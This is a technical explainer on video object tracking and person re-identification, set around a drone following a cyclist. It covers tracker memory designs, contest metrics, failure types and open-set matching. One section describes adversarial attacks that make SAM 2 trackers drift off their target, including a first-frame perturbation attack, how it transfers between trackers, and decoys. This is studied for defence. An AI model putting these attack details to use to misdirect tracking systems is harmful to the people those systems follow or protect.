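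An outside test found a smaller advantage. *Benchmarking SAM2-based Trackers on FMOX* (Aktas, Markham and colleagues, 2025) compared four trackers on 46 videos of fast-moving objects, many of them small and blurred. DAM4SAM had the best mean overlap, 0.505 against 0.461 for SAM 2, but it scored zero on at least one video. The original SAM 2 did better on one of the four groups of videos. These videos mainly test whether a tracker can follow fast objects, not whether it can distinguish similar ones, so the results give little evidence about whether DAM4SAM can tell two cyclists apart. They show that its memory rules don't ruin tracking in conditions its designers weren't targeting.

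### Checking a frame before trusting it

DAM4SAM's thresholds don't need fine tuning. Its average scores hardly changed when the box comparison used a threshold anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9 instead of 0.7. Alansari, Michael and colleagues (2026) argue in *SENTRY* that fixed thresholds often fail in cluttered scenes, and they show DAM4SAM picking the wrong object in one. Both findings can be right, because the average can stay stable even if the tracker fails in particular scenes.

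Alansari and colleagues think the main cause of drift is that SAM 2 chooses a mask by its predicted overlap and then writes it straight into memory. Before a mask is written, their program, SENTRY, checks where each candidate came from by tracking it backwards through the previous ten frames. If the candidate is the sister, the backward path should overlap the tracker's recent record of her path. If it is the other cyclist, the path should lead back to where that cyclist was. SENTRY selects the candidate with the highest average overlap across the ten frames. If every match is poor, it uses a prediction from the target's recent motion instead.

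This check uses information that a single frame doesn't contain, and it could well stop a tracker from jumping between two riders who are side by side in full view. Alansari and colleagues report gains on nine sets of test videos with several trackers. The version built on the large SAM 2 model processed 32.8 frames a second on a data-center graphics processor.

But ten frames last only a third of a second at 30 frames a second, and SENTRY itself chose the masks that make up the path it treats as the sister's. If the box has been on the other cyclist for longer than a third of a second, SENTRY is now comparing candidates with the other cyclist's path. SENTRY also keeps the paths of rejected candidates as examples of what the target is not. The sister could therefore end up among the rejected candidates, as she could with DaSiamRPN, and the check would then help to keep the drone on the wrong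 person.

*Drift-Resilient Temporal Priors for Visual Tracking* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a wrong prediction gets "baked into" the target model and leads to further wrong predictions. The paper adds a module, DTPTrack, to several existing trackers. The module gives each past frame a reliability score between 0 and 1 and reduces the frame's influence accordingly, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright.

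In its main version, the tracker works with five frames: the one that the person marked, three earlier frames with the tracker's own boxes, and the current one. The module condenses the contents of each past box into a list of numbers, $s_i$. A small network assigns the reliability scores $c_i$, and the module multiplies the two:

$$\hat{s}_i = c_i \, s_i, \qquad c_0 = 1$$

The tracker then uses the results to guide its search in the current frame. If a tree hid half of the sister in one of the three earlier frames, that frame might get a score of 0.2 and have little influence on the search. Frame 0, which the person marked, always gets a score of 1.

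With that fixed score, the module raised the tracker's result on LaSOT from 73.3 to 74.3. When Huang and colleagues let the network score the person's frame as well, the result fell to 73.2, erasing the gain. Replacing the learned scores with a fixed threshold lowered it further, to 72.0.

On DiDi, the module cut the drift rate, roughly the share of frames in which the tracker reports the target somewhere it isn't, from 0.100 to 0.080. Quality rose from 0.668 to 0.680 and robustness from 0.809 to 0.840. The drift rate measures drift more directly than the quality score does, but the improvement is modest, since four-fifths of the drift remained. The design also has a gap, because the network that assigns the scores receives the lists for the three recent frames but not the list for the person's frame. It can learn that a blurred or half-hidden view is unreliable, but it has little reason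 to give low scores to three sharp views of the wrong cyclist.

### Learning what to forget

In the newest results, these hand-written rules look less important on SAM 3 than they did on SAM 2. Čížek, Straka and colleagues (2026), in *SAM3RL*, moved five of them, including DAM4SAM's, to SAM 3. In their tests on DiDi, scored out of 100, DAM4SAM's memory rules raised SAM 2.1 from 64.8 to 68.5 but SAM 3 only from 71.4 to 71.8. SAM 3 without the rules therefore scored higher than SAM 2.1 with them.

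This is probably partly because SAM 3 already includes one of DAM4SAM's fixes. Apart from the most recent frame, SAM 3 stores only frames in which it predicts that the target is present, so a second of frames showing only the barn no longer erases its memory of the target.

DAM4SAM's rules can still help SAM 3. They raised its score from 61.7 to 65.0 on a set of videos with unfamiliar kinds of objects, but lowered its scores on three of the four main collections that test exact outlines. Čížek and colleagues adapted the rules to SAM 3 themselves and kept the settings used for SAM 2, so better settings might recover some of the lost benefit.

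Čížek and colleagues replaced the rules with a small network that learned from experience which frame to discard. Whenever a new frame arrives, the memory has one too many, and the network picks one of the seven that the tracker marked, possibly the new one. It can never discard the frame that the person marked. During training, the network earned a reward for each frame:

$$r_t = q_t - b_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the overlap between the tracker's box and the true one, with the maximum score for correctly reporting that the target is absent, and $b_t$ is the score SAM 3's normal rule achieved on the same frame. The training weighted later rewards as heavily as immediate ones, so the network could lose reward on many later frames if a bad choice led the tracker onto the wrong object. A rule based only on how good the current mask seems does not take those later mistakes into account.

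Unlike the hand-written rules, the network learned to spread its memory further back in time. It also rejected the frames with the highest predicted quality about as often as frames in which the target seemed to be absent, while storing nearly all the middling ones. In a video of a rabbit, it stored few frames while the animal sat still and many when it hopped off. Rejecting the best views makes sense if they usually repeat what the memory already contains. This suggests that a frame with a confident mask is not necessarily useful to remember, although the designers of earlier rules had mostly assumed it was.

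The resulting tracker, SAM3RL, improved on SAM 3 in 11 of 12 sets of tests. On the 2026 edition of a yearly tracking contest, quality rose from 66.4 to 70.0. On DiDi, whose videos are full of lookalikes, it scored 72.0, and all seven versions of SAM 3 scored between 70.8 and 72.0, so the choice of which frames to store now seems to make little difference for such videos. Some of the 28 points still missing from a perfect score of 100 come from inexact outlines, but others must come from failures that a better choice of stored frames didn't prevent.

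SAM3RL learned from ground-truth boxes, but in flight it has much the same information as the other trackers. If it switched to the wrong person, it would manage its memory of that person as well as it had managed its memory of the right one.

All of these newer trackers keep the frame that the person marked and never let their own output replace it. Čížek and colleagues found that this safeguard can fail because of an ordinary software bug. SAM 3's software copied the mask for the first frame from one part of the computer's memory to another, and sometimes read the copy before it was complete, picking up leftover data from the previous video. The tracker then stored that data as the person's designation and failed from the first frame onward.

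The fault occurred only when the user had drawn a box, the software was moving data off the graphics processor, and it had already processed another video in the same session. This combination is fairly ordinary. Fixing the fault raised SAM 3's score on one set of long videos from 71.4 to 77.1, a larger gain than any of the memory rules later achieved on those videos. A drone program could guard against this fault by comparing the stored outline with the one the operator approved before the flight.

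## How tracks fail, by accident and by attack

That software fault ruins a track from the first frame, but most failures begin after a track has started well. Some kinds are easier for the operator to notice than others. The table lists seven kinds, using the two cyclists as the example for the first six and an egg for the last.

| Failure | Usual cause | What the screen shows | Silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
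| Slow slide onto the background | Small errors add up as the tracker updates its target model | The box creeps off the rider and onto a hedge | Usually |
| Jump to a distractor | For a moment, a lookalike matches the target model better than the target does | The box leaps across the picture to another rider | Usually, though software can flag the leap |
| Swap when two objects cross | Both riders are in nearly the same place, and one hides the other | Almost nothing | Yes |
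| Capture of a lookalike while the target is absent | The tracker accepts the best match in view, although the target is behind a barn | The box sits on a rider, perhaps after a short gap | Yes, and it can end a "target lost" warning |
| Growth or shrinkage between part and whole | The edge of the target is fainter than some other edge nearby | The outline swells to take in the bicycle, or shrinks to the helmet | Yes |
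| Freezing until the target happens to return | The tracker finds no match and keeps its last position | The box stands still, then seems to work again | Yes, if the box stays on the screen |
| Change in the target itself | Someone cracks the egg | The outline covers the shell, the contents or both | Yes, and it may not be an error |

Some silent failures are harder to spot than others. If the box slides onto a hedge, the system reports nothing, but the operator sees a hedge in the middle of her picture. A swap is harder to notice because she still sees a cyclist in a dark jacket. One track can also fail in several of these ways in a row. The box might slide off the sister onto the lane, freeze there, and then lock onto the next rider who passes through it.

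A tracker that freezes can look as if it worked correctly. Suppose the drone is hovering when the tracker loses the sister at a bend and leaves the box where it was. If she turns round and rides back through that spot, the tracker resumes tracking her. Anyone who checks only the end of the video will see the box on the right person.

### Counting failures frame by frame

The yearly Visual Object Tracking and Segmentation (VOTS) contest counts some of these failures. Each program gets the outline of one or more targets in the first frame. In every later frame, it has to outline each target or report it absent. *The First Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2023 Challenge Results* (Kristan, Matas and colleagues, 2023) introduced separate scores for different kinds of error.

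In a frame where the sister is in view, the tracker can be on her, report her absent, or report her somewhere she isn't. Besides robustness, the contest has a score for each of the two errors. *Not-Reported Error* (NRE) is the share of these frames in which the tracker wrongly reports her absent, and *Drift-Rate Error* (DRE) is the share in which it has drifted off her. The three add up to the whole:

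$$\text{Robustness} + \text{NRE} + \text{DRE} = 1$$

*Absence-Detection Quality* (ADQ) measures how often the tracker reports her absent in frames where she is out of view.

*The Second Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2024 Challenge Results*, by Kristan, Matas and colleagues, covers the following year. The winner, S3_Track, followed its target in 88.9% of the frames where the target was visible. It wrongly reported the target absent in 7% and drifted off it in 4%, so drift made up a little over a third of its failures on visible targets. When the target was gone, S3_Track correctly reported it absent in 78% of frames (an ADQ of 0.78) and still marked something as the target in the other 22%.

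Suppose a flight has 1,000 frames with the sister in view and 200 with her out of view, and the tracker performs at these rates. It draws 889 boxes on her, 41 on something else while she is visible, and 44 on something else while she is gone. The operator sees 974 boxes, and 85 of them, about one in eleven, are wrong. More than half of the wrong boxes appear in the frames where she is out of view, which make up only a sixth of the flight and are left out of the robustness score.

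The contest has 144 videos, averaging about 2,000 frames each, with 341 targets in total. About half of the targets (168) leave the picture and come back at least once. Half of the absences last 18 frames or fewer, or 0.6 seconds at 30 frames a second, so a sister who spends ten seconds behind a barn is gone for much longer than most targets are. The organizers keep the correct outlines on their own server and allow each team only ten scoring attempts, which makes it hard to tune a program to these videos.

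Kristan and colleagues count drift onto the background and drift onto another target as the same failure. This makes sense for a contest, since the tracker has lost its target either way. But the contest therefore doesn't score referent switches separately, and a DRE of 0.04 could come entirely from drift onto hedges or entirely from drift onto the wrong cyclists. The organizers could measure some switches with the data they already have. The median video has two marked targets, so they could count how often the outline for one lands on the other. This count would still miss switches to lookalikes that nobody has outlined.

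The scores also count frames rather than events. The 41 drifted frames in the example could be a single switch lasting 1.4 seconds or 41 separate flickers, which would need different fixes. A lasting switch also lowers the score far more near the start of a video than near the end, even though the mistake is the same.

Drift probably makes up a larger share of failures in scenes full of lookalikes. If Huang and colleagues used the contest's definitions on DiDi, drift accounted for about 52% of their starting tracker's failures, compared with 36% of S3_Track's. The two trackers are different, so the videos may explain only part of the difference.

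### Later contests, and targets that change

*The Third Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2025 Challenge Results* (Kristan, Matas and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 32 submissions across three events. Čížek and colleagues later ran SAM 3 and their own SAM3RL on the 2025 videos and got quality scores of 73.4 and 76.9 out of 100. Both scored about seven points lower on the 2026 set, which adds more videos to the 2025 ones, so the larger set is harder. The quality score combines every kind of error, so we can't tell from these figures whether newer trackers drift less often than S3_Track did.

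One of the 2025 events tests trackers in real time. Frames arrive 20 times a second, and if a program hasn't finished with one frame when the next arrives, its previous outline counts again. A slow program's outline therefore freezes even if the program would have found the target. Under this rule, SAM 3's score fell from 73.4 to 69.1, while that of SAM3RL, which updates its memory less often, fell from 76.9 to 75.1. The score of HiM3SAM, a version of SAM 3 with more elaborate motion prediction, fell from 72.5 to 58.8. A drone designer who chose between trackers by their scores on recorded video could easily pick one that does worse in flight.

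Another event tests programs on targets that change, such as an egg that someone cracks. Its 2024 edition used 713 videos, 71 of them for the final test. The organizers score only the last quarter of each video, about five seconds on average, when the change is mostly complete, so that a program can't earn most of its points while the egg is still whole.

The annotators' outlines define the correct answer. They left out regions whose extent was unclear because of motion blur or a partly transparent object. This is sensible for blurry edges, but someone still has to decide which part counts as the target, as with the torn sheet of paper.

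### How often lookalikes interfere

The drift rate doesn't separate hedges from lookalikes, so researchers need another way to measure how much trouble lookalikes cause. Wang and colleagues showed that greying out the competing regions raised scores by up to 4.35 points. They also built SOIBench for the same paper, a procedure for finding the frames in which similar objects interfere with tracking.

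Four leading trackers run on the same video. For each frame, each tracker maps how likely the target is to be at each location. If the map has a strong peak somewhere other than on the true target, that tracker counts as a vote for interference. The vote counts even if the tracker's final box is right, because a map with one peak on the sister and another on the other cyclist shows that the tracker came close to a mistake. A frame qualifies if it gets votes from at least three of the four trackers.

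On LaSOT, the standard collection, this procedure selected just over 12,000 of 685,000 frames, or about 2%. That understates how common interference is, because the procedure ignores very small targets and, to save annotators work, usually skips the 29 frames after each one it selects. Each selected frame could therefore stand for up to 30 frames of interference, so the true share could be anywhere from 2% to roughly half, even without counting very small targets. A more informative figure is that 43.5% of the videos contained more than 15 selected frames.

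The selection also depends on the four trackers, because it finds the moments that confuse them. A tracker with different weaknesses might handle some of those moments easily and fail at ones the selection missed. Wang and colleagues see this dependence as an advantage, because anyone can rerun the procedure with better trackers and drop the frames that no longer cause trouble.

They then tested whether written descriptions would help. A model drafted a description for each selected frame, and trained annotators corrected it. Each description said where the target was, what it looked like, what it was doing and how it differed from similar objects nearby. The scores of trackers designed to use text changed by between −0.26 and +0.71 points. Wang and colleagues got a larger gain, up to 0.93 points, by adding a vision-language model (a large model that takes both pictures and text) to an ordinary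 tracker.

Even that is small compared with the 4.35 points from greying out the lookalikes. This may be partly because the program calls the vision-language model only when the tracker's confidence falls below a threshold. If the box has moved cleanly to the other cyclist and confidence stays high, the program never uses the description that could have corrected it.

### Scenes chosen to be difficult

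For *MOSEv2*, Ding, Ying and colleagues (2025) chose videos of difficult scenes. Every video had to contain several objects, preferably a crowd of similar ones, and something had to hide an object at some point. They also looked for objects that disappear and come back. The dataset has 5,024 videos, with 10,074 marked objects and more than 700,000 masks.

They tested 20 programs that outline objects in video. The score averages the overlap between the program's mask and the correct one with a measure of how well their edges agree. These are the results for SAM 2 and for Cutie, another well-known program, on an older collection called DAVIS and on both editions of MOSE:

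| Program | DAVIS 2017 | MOSEv1 | MOSEv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 50.9 |
| Cutie | 87.9 | 69.9 | 43.9 |

A program that scores close to the maximum on DAVIS, where targets tend to be large and isolated, scores only about half the maximum on MOSEv2. Lookalikes can't explain the whole drop, because MOSEv2 also adds fog, night scenes, camouflaged animals, shadows as targets and cuts between camera shots. In one video, similar blocks differ mainly in the writing on them, so a program has to read it to tell them apart. In another, the target is invisible, and the program has to infer its position from the movement around it.

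Newer programs perform somewhat better. In tests by Čížek and colleagues, SAM 3 scored 59.8 on MOSEv2 and SAM3RL scored 60.9. The researchers also moved five sets of hand-written memory rules to SAM 3, and each set lowered its MOSEv2 score.

In spring 2026, the PVUW challenge, a video understanding contest, used 703 clips of this kind. It attracted 76 teams, 38 of which submitted valid results. Liu and colleagues, who organized it, report a winning score of 88.45, but the winning team reports 56.91. The lower figure is more believable because it is close to other results on MOSEv2. The two scores might use different measures of edge accuracy, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

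The winning team added a check on SAM 3's tracking when the target was tiny or hard to identify by appearance alone. For tiny targets, a separate tracker followed the same object. If its box overlapped too little with SAM 3's and its confidence was high enough, the program used that tracker's box to correct SAM 3. This catches a switch only if the two trackers don't make the same mistake, and a second tracker that is confident but wrong could move SAM 3 off the right target.

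The second-placed team's program checks each frame for changes in appearance, movement and shape, and for candidate masks that are nearly tied. When a frame looks unreliable, the program follows several possibilities at once, including that the target is absent. It keeps a separate copy of its memory for each possibility, so a wrong guess can't corrupt the main memory. If the two cyclists crossed under the trees, the program could follow both riders and choose between them after they separated. It would still need to detect that the crossing was doubtful and have some evidence to tell the riders apart.

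A second contest in 2026 also used MOSEv2. *Competitive Memory Readout for Robust Video Object Segmentation* (2026), which came second, compares stored evidence of the target with stored evidence of competitors of the same kind. It scored 66.20 overall and 81.57 for handling disappearance, but did substantially worse when targets came back. A drone with this pattern of results would usually detect that the sister had gone behind the barn, but would be less reliable at picking the right rider afterwards.

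### Making a tracker switch on purpose

Some people would like a tracker to fail. Someone might object to a drone following them, a thief might want a security camera to follow a passer-by instead, and a rival might want to spoil a film-maker's footage. They would generally do better if the tracker switched to another target without an alert than if it lost its target, because a "target lost" message brings the operator back to the screen.

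An attacker who controls only the scene can put things in front of the camera. One with access to the video link or the onboard computer can alter the images before the tracker receives them. One who can interfere with the model's training can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden fault that a particular input later triggers.

*Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that alters the pictures to make the tracker more likely to confuse its target with other things already in the scene. Earlier attacks interfered with how trackers place their boxes, or used artificial motion blur or errors in the first frame. Many of them targeted older trackers and don't carry over readily to SAM 2. Previous attacks on SAM 2 mostly tried to damage or erase its mask.

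Their attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal numbers, and makes very small changes to the brightness and color of the pixels. In one version, the attacker changes every frame of the video, by at most about 3% of the full range. In the other, the attacker changes only the frame in which the person marks the target, by at most about 1.6%. These are the results for SAM 2.1, as percentages of the frames in which the target was visible:

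| Condition | On the target | Wrongly reported absent | Drifted off the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Every frame altered | 73.4 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| Only the first frame altered | 25.0 | 65.7 | 9.3 |

The first-frame attack does far more damage overall, but nearly nine-tenths of the failures it causes are reports that the target is absent, so an operator would at least know that something had gone wrong. When the attacker alters every frame, about two-fifths of the failures are drift. This version causes slightly more drift than the first-frame attack but leaves the tracker on its target most of the time, and an operator would probably find it harder to notice. The best earlier attack of this type caused drift in only 2.5% of frames.

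These drift figures have the same weakness as the contest scores because they include drift onto the background. The attacker also doesn't choose a new target in advance, so the attack might make the drone stop tracking the sister but couldn't reliably make it follow a particular other person.

The first-frame attack works so well because SAM 2 keeps the frame the person marked in memory throughout the flight, even if an attacker has corrupted it. A confirmation screen would help little, because the operator would see the box correctly placed around her sister in a normal-looking picture. Confirming the target again in a later, unaltered frame might help, since that frame would also go into memory. This is a guess based on how the memory works, and the study didn't measure it.

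### How far the attack carries

An attacker often won't know which program a drone is running. Gebremedhin and colleagues therefore prepared altered pictures for one program and tried them on another. They used SAM 2.1 and four programs built on it, including DAM4SAM, the version with a separate memory for lookalikes. Without an attack, SAM 2.1's quality was 0.836 out of 1. Pictures prepared for a different program lowered quality to between 0.447 and 0.642 when every frame was altered, and to between 0.076 and 0.192 when only the first frame was altered.

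All of these programs share the same large network and differ mainly in how they manage memory or choose masks, so a weakness in one unsurprisingly appears in the others. The attack also worked across SAM 2.1 models of different sizes, which is stronger evidence that it transfers, though those models still belong to one family. Many current trackers belong to it too, and according to Čížek and colleagues, 92% of the entries in the 2026 VOTS contest derived from the SAM family. Some of these entries were built on SAM 3, and the results above don't show whether the attack would work on them.

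In the version that alters every frame, the attacker works out the changes from the video, which doesn't exist yet for a live flight. Gebremedhin and colleagues partly tested this problem by preparing changes from about the first 100 frames of ten videos and measuring their effect up to frame 1,000. The attack weakened, and SAM 2.1's quality rose by 28.7%, but much of the effect remained. The first-frame attack doesn't need later frames. It reduced quality to 0.131 when the attacker had only the first frame, compared with 0.076 when the attacker could also study the next frames.

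The study's exact figures probably don't predict what would happen on a difficult flight, because its results without an attack are much better than those reported elsewhere. The tracker failed in only 1.1% of frames across five collections of videos, including DiDi, while Videnović and colleagues found that SAM 2.1 failed in 11.3% of frames on DiDi alone. Its score of 82.57 on MOSEv2 without an attack is also far above the 50.9 that Ding and colleagues reported for SAM 2. The researchers may have used easier selections of videos or different scoring. The comparison between attacked and unattacked runs within the study is still informative, because the increase in failures, from 1.1% to 26.6%, is so large.

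All of these attacks change the picture data. An attacker who can only change the scene has a harder job, because the camera sees any object they place in it from changing distances and angles and in changing light. They can't adjust every pixel or limit the change to the one frame in which the operator clicks. But a decoy that resembles the target may be enough, since ordinary lookalikes already cause switches, and it requires no knowledge of the tracker. The decoy may not cause a switch, though, and the attacker has little control over when one happens.

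### What the defences achieve

Gebremedhin and colleagues tested two defences against the attack that alters every frame. One, Robust-SAM, adjusts selected parts of the network using attacked images. The other leaves the network unchanged and gives less weight to memories in which the tracker had low confidence.

| Defence | Quality under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.420 |
| Less weight for low-confidence memories | 0.476 |
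| Robust-SAM | 0.515 |
| Both | 0.532 |

Together, the two recovered about a quarter of the lost quality and reduced drift from 10.83% of frames to 8.45%, also about a quarter of the way back to normal. The memory defence gains the least. It shares a weakness with other checks based on confidence, because it can't reduce the weight of a wrong memory that the tracker stored with high confidence.

The memory designs that help with natural lookalikes also give a little protection against attacks. DAM4SAM resisted the first-frame attack better than the other tested programs, but it also keeps the corrupted first frame, and its performance still fell sharply.

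A drone maker could also have the camera digitally sign each frame so that the tracker could reject any frame altered after it left the camera. This would protect every frame, including the first, without changing the tracking model. It would not stop a decoy, because the camera would sign an accurate picture of the wrong cyclist.

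## Finding the target again after it has been lost

Two similar cyclists are hardest to tell apart after the target has been out of view. While the sister is in view, the tracker can rely partly on her position in the previous frame. After she has spent ten seconds behind a barn, the rider who comes out on the other side could be someone else, and the drone has to identify the rider mainly by appearance.

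### From a picture to a decision

Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, describes the usual method of re-identification. A detector finds each person in an image and cuts out a small picture of them. A neural network then turns each picture into a *vector*, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions. Pictures of the same person should land close together. The program takes a picture of the person it is looking for, the *query*, and compares it with every picture in a *gallery* of candidates:

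$$s(I, G_i) = 1 - d(f(I), f(G_i))$$

Here $I$ is the query, $G_i$ is a picture in the gallery, $f$ is the network, $d$ is the distance between two vectors and $s$ is the similarity. The program ranks the gallery pictures from most to least similar. The drone must then accept or reject the top candidate. The simplest rule is to accept it if its similarity is above a threshold.

The network usually learns from sets of three pictures: one of a person ($a$), another of the same person ($p$) and one of somebody else ($n$). The penalty during training is

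$$\max(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is a safety margin, say 0.3. If two pictures of the sister are 0.5 apart and the other cyclist is only 0.4 from the first, the penalty is 0.4. It falls to zero once the other cyclist is at least 0.3 further away than the sister's own second picture. The penalty depends only on the difference between two distances, so it teaches the network which pictures are closer, but not how close two pictures must be to show the same person. The designer has to find the threshold separately.

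### Scoring a gallery of five people

Suppose the query is the saved picture of the sister, and the gallery holds six pictures of five people at a junction.

| Rank | Picture | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sister in her jacket | 0.88 |
| 2 | The other cyclist | 0.84 |
| 3 | The sister without her jacket | 0.61 |
| 4 | A walker | 0.45 |
| 5 | A farmer | 0.38 |
| 6 | A child | 0.22 |

*Rank-1 accuracy* is the share of queries for which the top picture shows the right person, as it does here. *Average precision* also reflects the rest of the list. It is calculated by finding, at each correct picture, the share of pictures so far that are correct, and then averaging those shares. The sister's pictures are at ranks 1 and 3, so the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average is 0.83. If the results for a second query, a blurred picture of the walker, have the farmer first and the walker second,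 the average precision for that query is 1/2. Over both queries, rank-1 accuracy is 50% and *mean average precision* (mAP) is 0.67.

Suppose the sister is still behind the barn. Without her two pictures, the other cyclist ranks first with 0.84. A threshold of 0.86 would reject the cyclist, and would have accepted the sister at 0.88 if she had been in view, while a threshold of 0.80 would send the drone after the wrong person. Neither average precision nor rank-1 accuracy can measure this difference, because average precision divides by the number of correct pictures, which is now zero, and rank-1 accuracy gives no credit for choosing nobody.

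### Why the standard tests are too easy

Market-1501, the most common test set, comes from six cameras on a university campus. *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (2026) lists 3,368 queries and 13,115 gallery pictures, each set covering 750 people. The gallery normally includes another 2,798 pictures that count as wrong answers for every query, according to *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (2026). The test therefore contains strangers, but the right person is always there. The same is true of the usual test on MSMT17, a larger set with 4,101 people and 15 cameras.

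Programs now do very well under these conditions. *ANFI* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank-1 accuracy of 96.8% and an mAP of 95.7 out of 100 on Market-1501, and 90.3% and 82.9 on MSMT17. The method adjusts each picture's vector by comparing it with similar pictures in the gallery. This works best when the gallery has many pictures of each person, and Market-1501 has an average of 21.

Li and colleagues point out that easy gallery pictures can hide a method's weaknesses. When they cut the gallery to about one picture per person, seven of eight earlier methods that use similar pictures did worse than a program that ignored similar pictures. Their own method still helped a little, but its mean average precision (mAP) was only 66.1 on the tenth of queries that were hardest for a basic program. A half-hidden rider coming out from behind a barn is probably more like those queries than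 like the average one.

### When "none of these" is the right answer

An *open-set* test includes people who aren't in the gallery, so a program has to be able to reject every person in the gallery as a match. It can wrongly match an outsider to someone in the gallery, or it can miss a person who is there. A stricter threshold reduces the first error and increases the second.

*Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tests this with photographs of 306 statues, many of them nearly identical. The researchers made half of the 3,382 queries unanswerable by removing every photograph of the queried statue from the gallery. They then set the similarity threshold so that each of three image networks accepted 90% of the statues that were in the gallery. With those thresholds, the networks also accepted 38.3%, 67.4% and 21.6% of the statues that weren't. Using a margin instead of the raw similarity roughly halved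 these false matches, and reduced them to about one in thirteen for a network called DINOv3.

In the gallery without the sister, the other cyclist beats the walker by 0.84 to 0.45, but that large margin doesn't show whether the cyclist is the sister. It is better to compare a candidate with stored pictures of both the sister and the other cyclist. *RTracker* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an older tracker that works this way. It keeps up to ten samples of the target and ten of other things. When it loses the target, it searches the whole picture and resumes only if a candidate looks more like a stored target than like anything in the other group. This avoids a fixed threshold, but the tracker, like DaSiamRPN, can file a picture of the sister in the wrong group.

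Rank-1 accuracy is a poor guide to how well a program rejects outsiders. Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification*, compared ways of combining several recognition models on LTCC, a set of pictures of people in different clothes. An earlier method called QME had a rank-1 accuracy of 80.7%, and their method combined with QME had 80.5%. When the threshold let through only 1% of outsiders, QME missed 60.7% of the people who were in the gallery, while the new combination missed 29.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 29.1% figure had a standard deviation of 21 points across ten random choices of outsiders.

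Part of their method corrects for people who resemble many others. For each person in the gallery, it looks at the strongest tenth of the scores that other people get against that person, and takes their average $m$ and spread $s$. It then turns a raw score $F$ into

$$\tilde{F} = \frac{F - m}{s}$$

Suppose the sister's closest lookalikes average 0.76 with a spread of 0.04. A candidate who scores 0.84 against her gets a corrected score of 2. Another rider's closest lookalikes might average only 0.50 with a spread of 0.05, because that rider wears a yellow raincoat. A candidate who scores 0.70 against that rider gets a corrected score of 4, which is stronger evidence of a match despite the lower raw score. On CCVID, a video dataset with clothing changes, adding this correction cut misses from 19.1% to 11.0%.

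Yao and colleagues also let the program add newly accepted pictures to its gallery, much as a tracker updates its target model. This helped even with a fairly loose threshold. But the test was favourable, because the program started with about seven correct pictures per person and its top match was right about 95% of the time. A drone that starts with one picture of the sister has much less protection against adding a wrong picture.

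A threshold that works well in a test may not work on another flight. According to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), the best value depends on the matching program, the conditions and the people involved, so operators have to set it again for each use. One alternative, from *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), is to check how all of the top candidate's stored pictures rank. If the rider is the sister, several of her stored pictures should rank near the top, so a single high match is less convincing.

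### New clothes and unfamiliar cameras

Standard tests also rely on people keeping the same clothes on. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) describes three test settings, in which everyone wears the same clothes in the query and the gallery, everyone wears different clothes, or the gallery contains a mixture. PRCC, a common test set for changed clothes, has 221 people with two outfits each.

Changes of clothing have a large effect. The model in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reached an mAP of 92.5 on Market-1501 but only 46.2 on PRCC, where people change clothes, and the lower score still beat the methods it was compared with. The datasets differ in other ways too, but a program that has learned to recognize people by their clothes will clearly struggle when they change them.

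Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026), in *MINER*, choose training pictures that teach a network to recognize people after they change clothes. Their program picks different people who look alike, and for each person it picks the two outfits that look most different. The network then can't do well by matching clothes and has to use things like body shape. *MINER* reports the best results so far on four datasets with changes of clothes. The best mix of people and pictures per person ranged from 5 people with 17 pictures each on PRCC to 21 people with 4 each on a set of celebrity photographs, so the program adjusts the mix as it trains.

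If the sister takes off her jacket in view of the drone, the tracker can store her new look, but if she takes it off inside the café, the other cyclist may be the only one who still matches the stored pictures.

Unfamiliar cameras cause a similar drop. Balasubramanian took CLIP-ReID, trained on MSMT17, and tested it on other datasets without retraining. Its mAP was 66.2 on MSMT17, 50.6 on Market-1501 and 16.3 on LaST, a more varied dataset that also includes clothing changes. SigLIP2, a general image-text model not trained for re-identification, scored almost as high on LaST, at 14.0. A drone maker therefore can't assume that a model trained on street cameras will recognize a cyclist from the air.

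### How small errors add up

A drone may have to find its target many times in one flight. If each recovery is right with probability $q$, and one recovery tells us nothing about the next, the chance that all $n$ are right is $q^n$. Kristan and colleagues report that the VOTS targets that leave the picture and return do so a median of 3 times and a maximum of 23. With $q = 0.95$:

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86 \qquad 0.95^{23} \approx 0.31$$

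If a system has a 95% chance of finding the right target again after each absence, it would have an 86% chance of still being on the original target after 3 absences, but only a 31% chance after 23. To have a 95% chance after 23 absences, it would need a 99.8% chance of finding the right target each time.

The calculation assumes that recoveries are equally hard and independent, and that a drone that switches targets never gets back to the sister. All three assumptions can be wrong. A second mistake might return the drone to her, which would make the figure too low. A recovery late in the flight may be harder because the light has changed or she has taken off her jacket, which would make the figure too high.

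Differences between targets matter even more. Suppose the 95% is an average over two equal groups of targets, distinctive ones that the drone always finds again and hard ones that it finds 90% of the time. After 23 absences, the drone would still be on the original target in $(1 + 0.9^{23})/2$, or 54%, of flights. It would be on the original target in every flight with a distinctive target, but in only 9% of flights with a hard one. An operator following one of two riders in matching jackets should expect a figure closer to 9%.

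Lookalikes add up in the same way. If the drone wrongly accepts each one with probability 1%, the chance that it accepts at least one of 50 is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

To get this down to 1%, the drone could wrongly accept only about one lookalike in 5,000.

This calculation assumes 50 separate lookalikes, each with the same small chance of being mistaken for the target. If the same cyclist rides past 50 times, the drone may reject that cyclist every time or mistake them for the target on the first pass. The drone also has many chances to make a mistake about each person, because a rider in view for two seconds appears in 60 frames. These frames are too similar to count as 60 independent tests.

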